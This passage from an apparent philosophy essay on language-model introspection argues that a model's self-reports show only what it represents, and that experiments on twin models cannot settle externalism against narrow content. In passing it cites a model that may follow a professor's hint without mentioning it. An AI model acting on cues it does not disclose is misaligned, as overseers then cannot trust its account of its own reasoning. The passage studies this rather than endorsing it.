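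The premise also supports inferences only from what a model says to what it represents. It gives no reason to think that a model doesn't represent something it hasn't mentioned. The model that broke its lines at the right place was using line length before anyone asked about it, and a model that doesn't mention the professor's hint may still be following it.

None of these experiments can test externalism, because they would give the same results on the twin models from Earth and Twin Earth. Suppose both models write, "I am thinking about water." An externalist about words and states can say that each sentence matches the state behind it. Someone who holds that the states have only narrow content will say that neither sentence matches exactly, because each is more specific than its state. They could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether the words match the states.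 Asking the models wouldn't settle the disagreement, since both would give the same reply.
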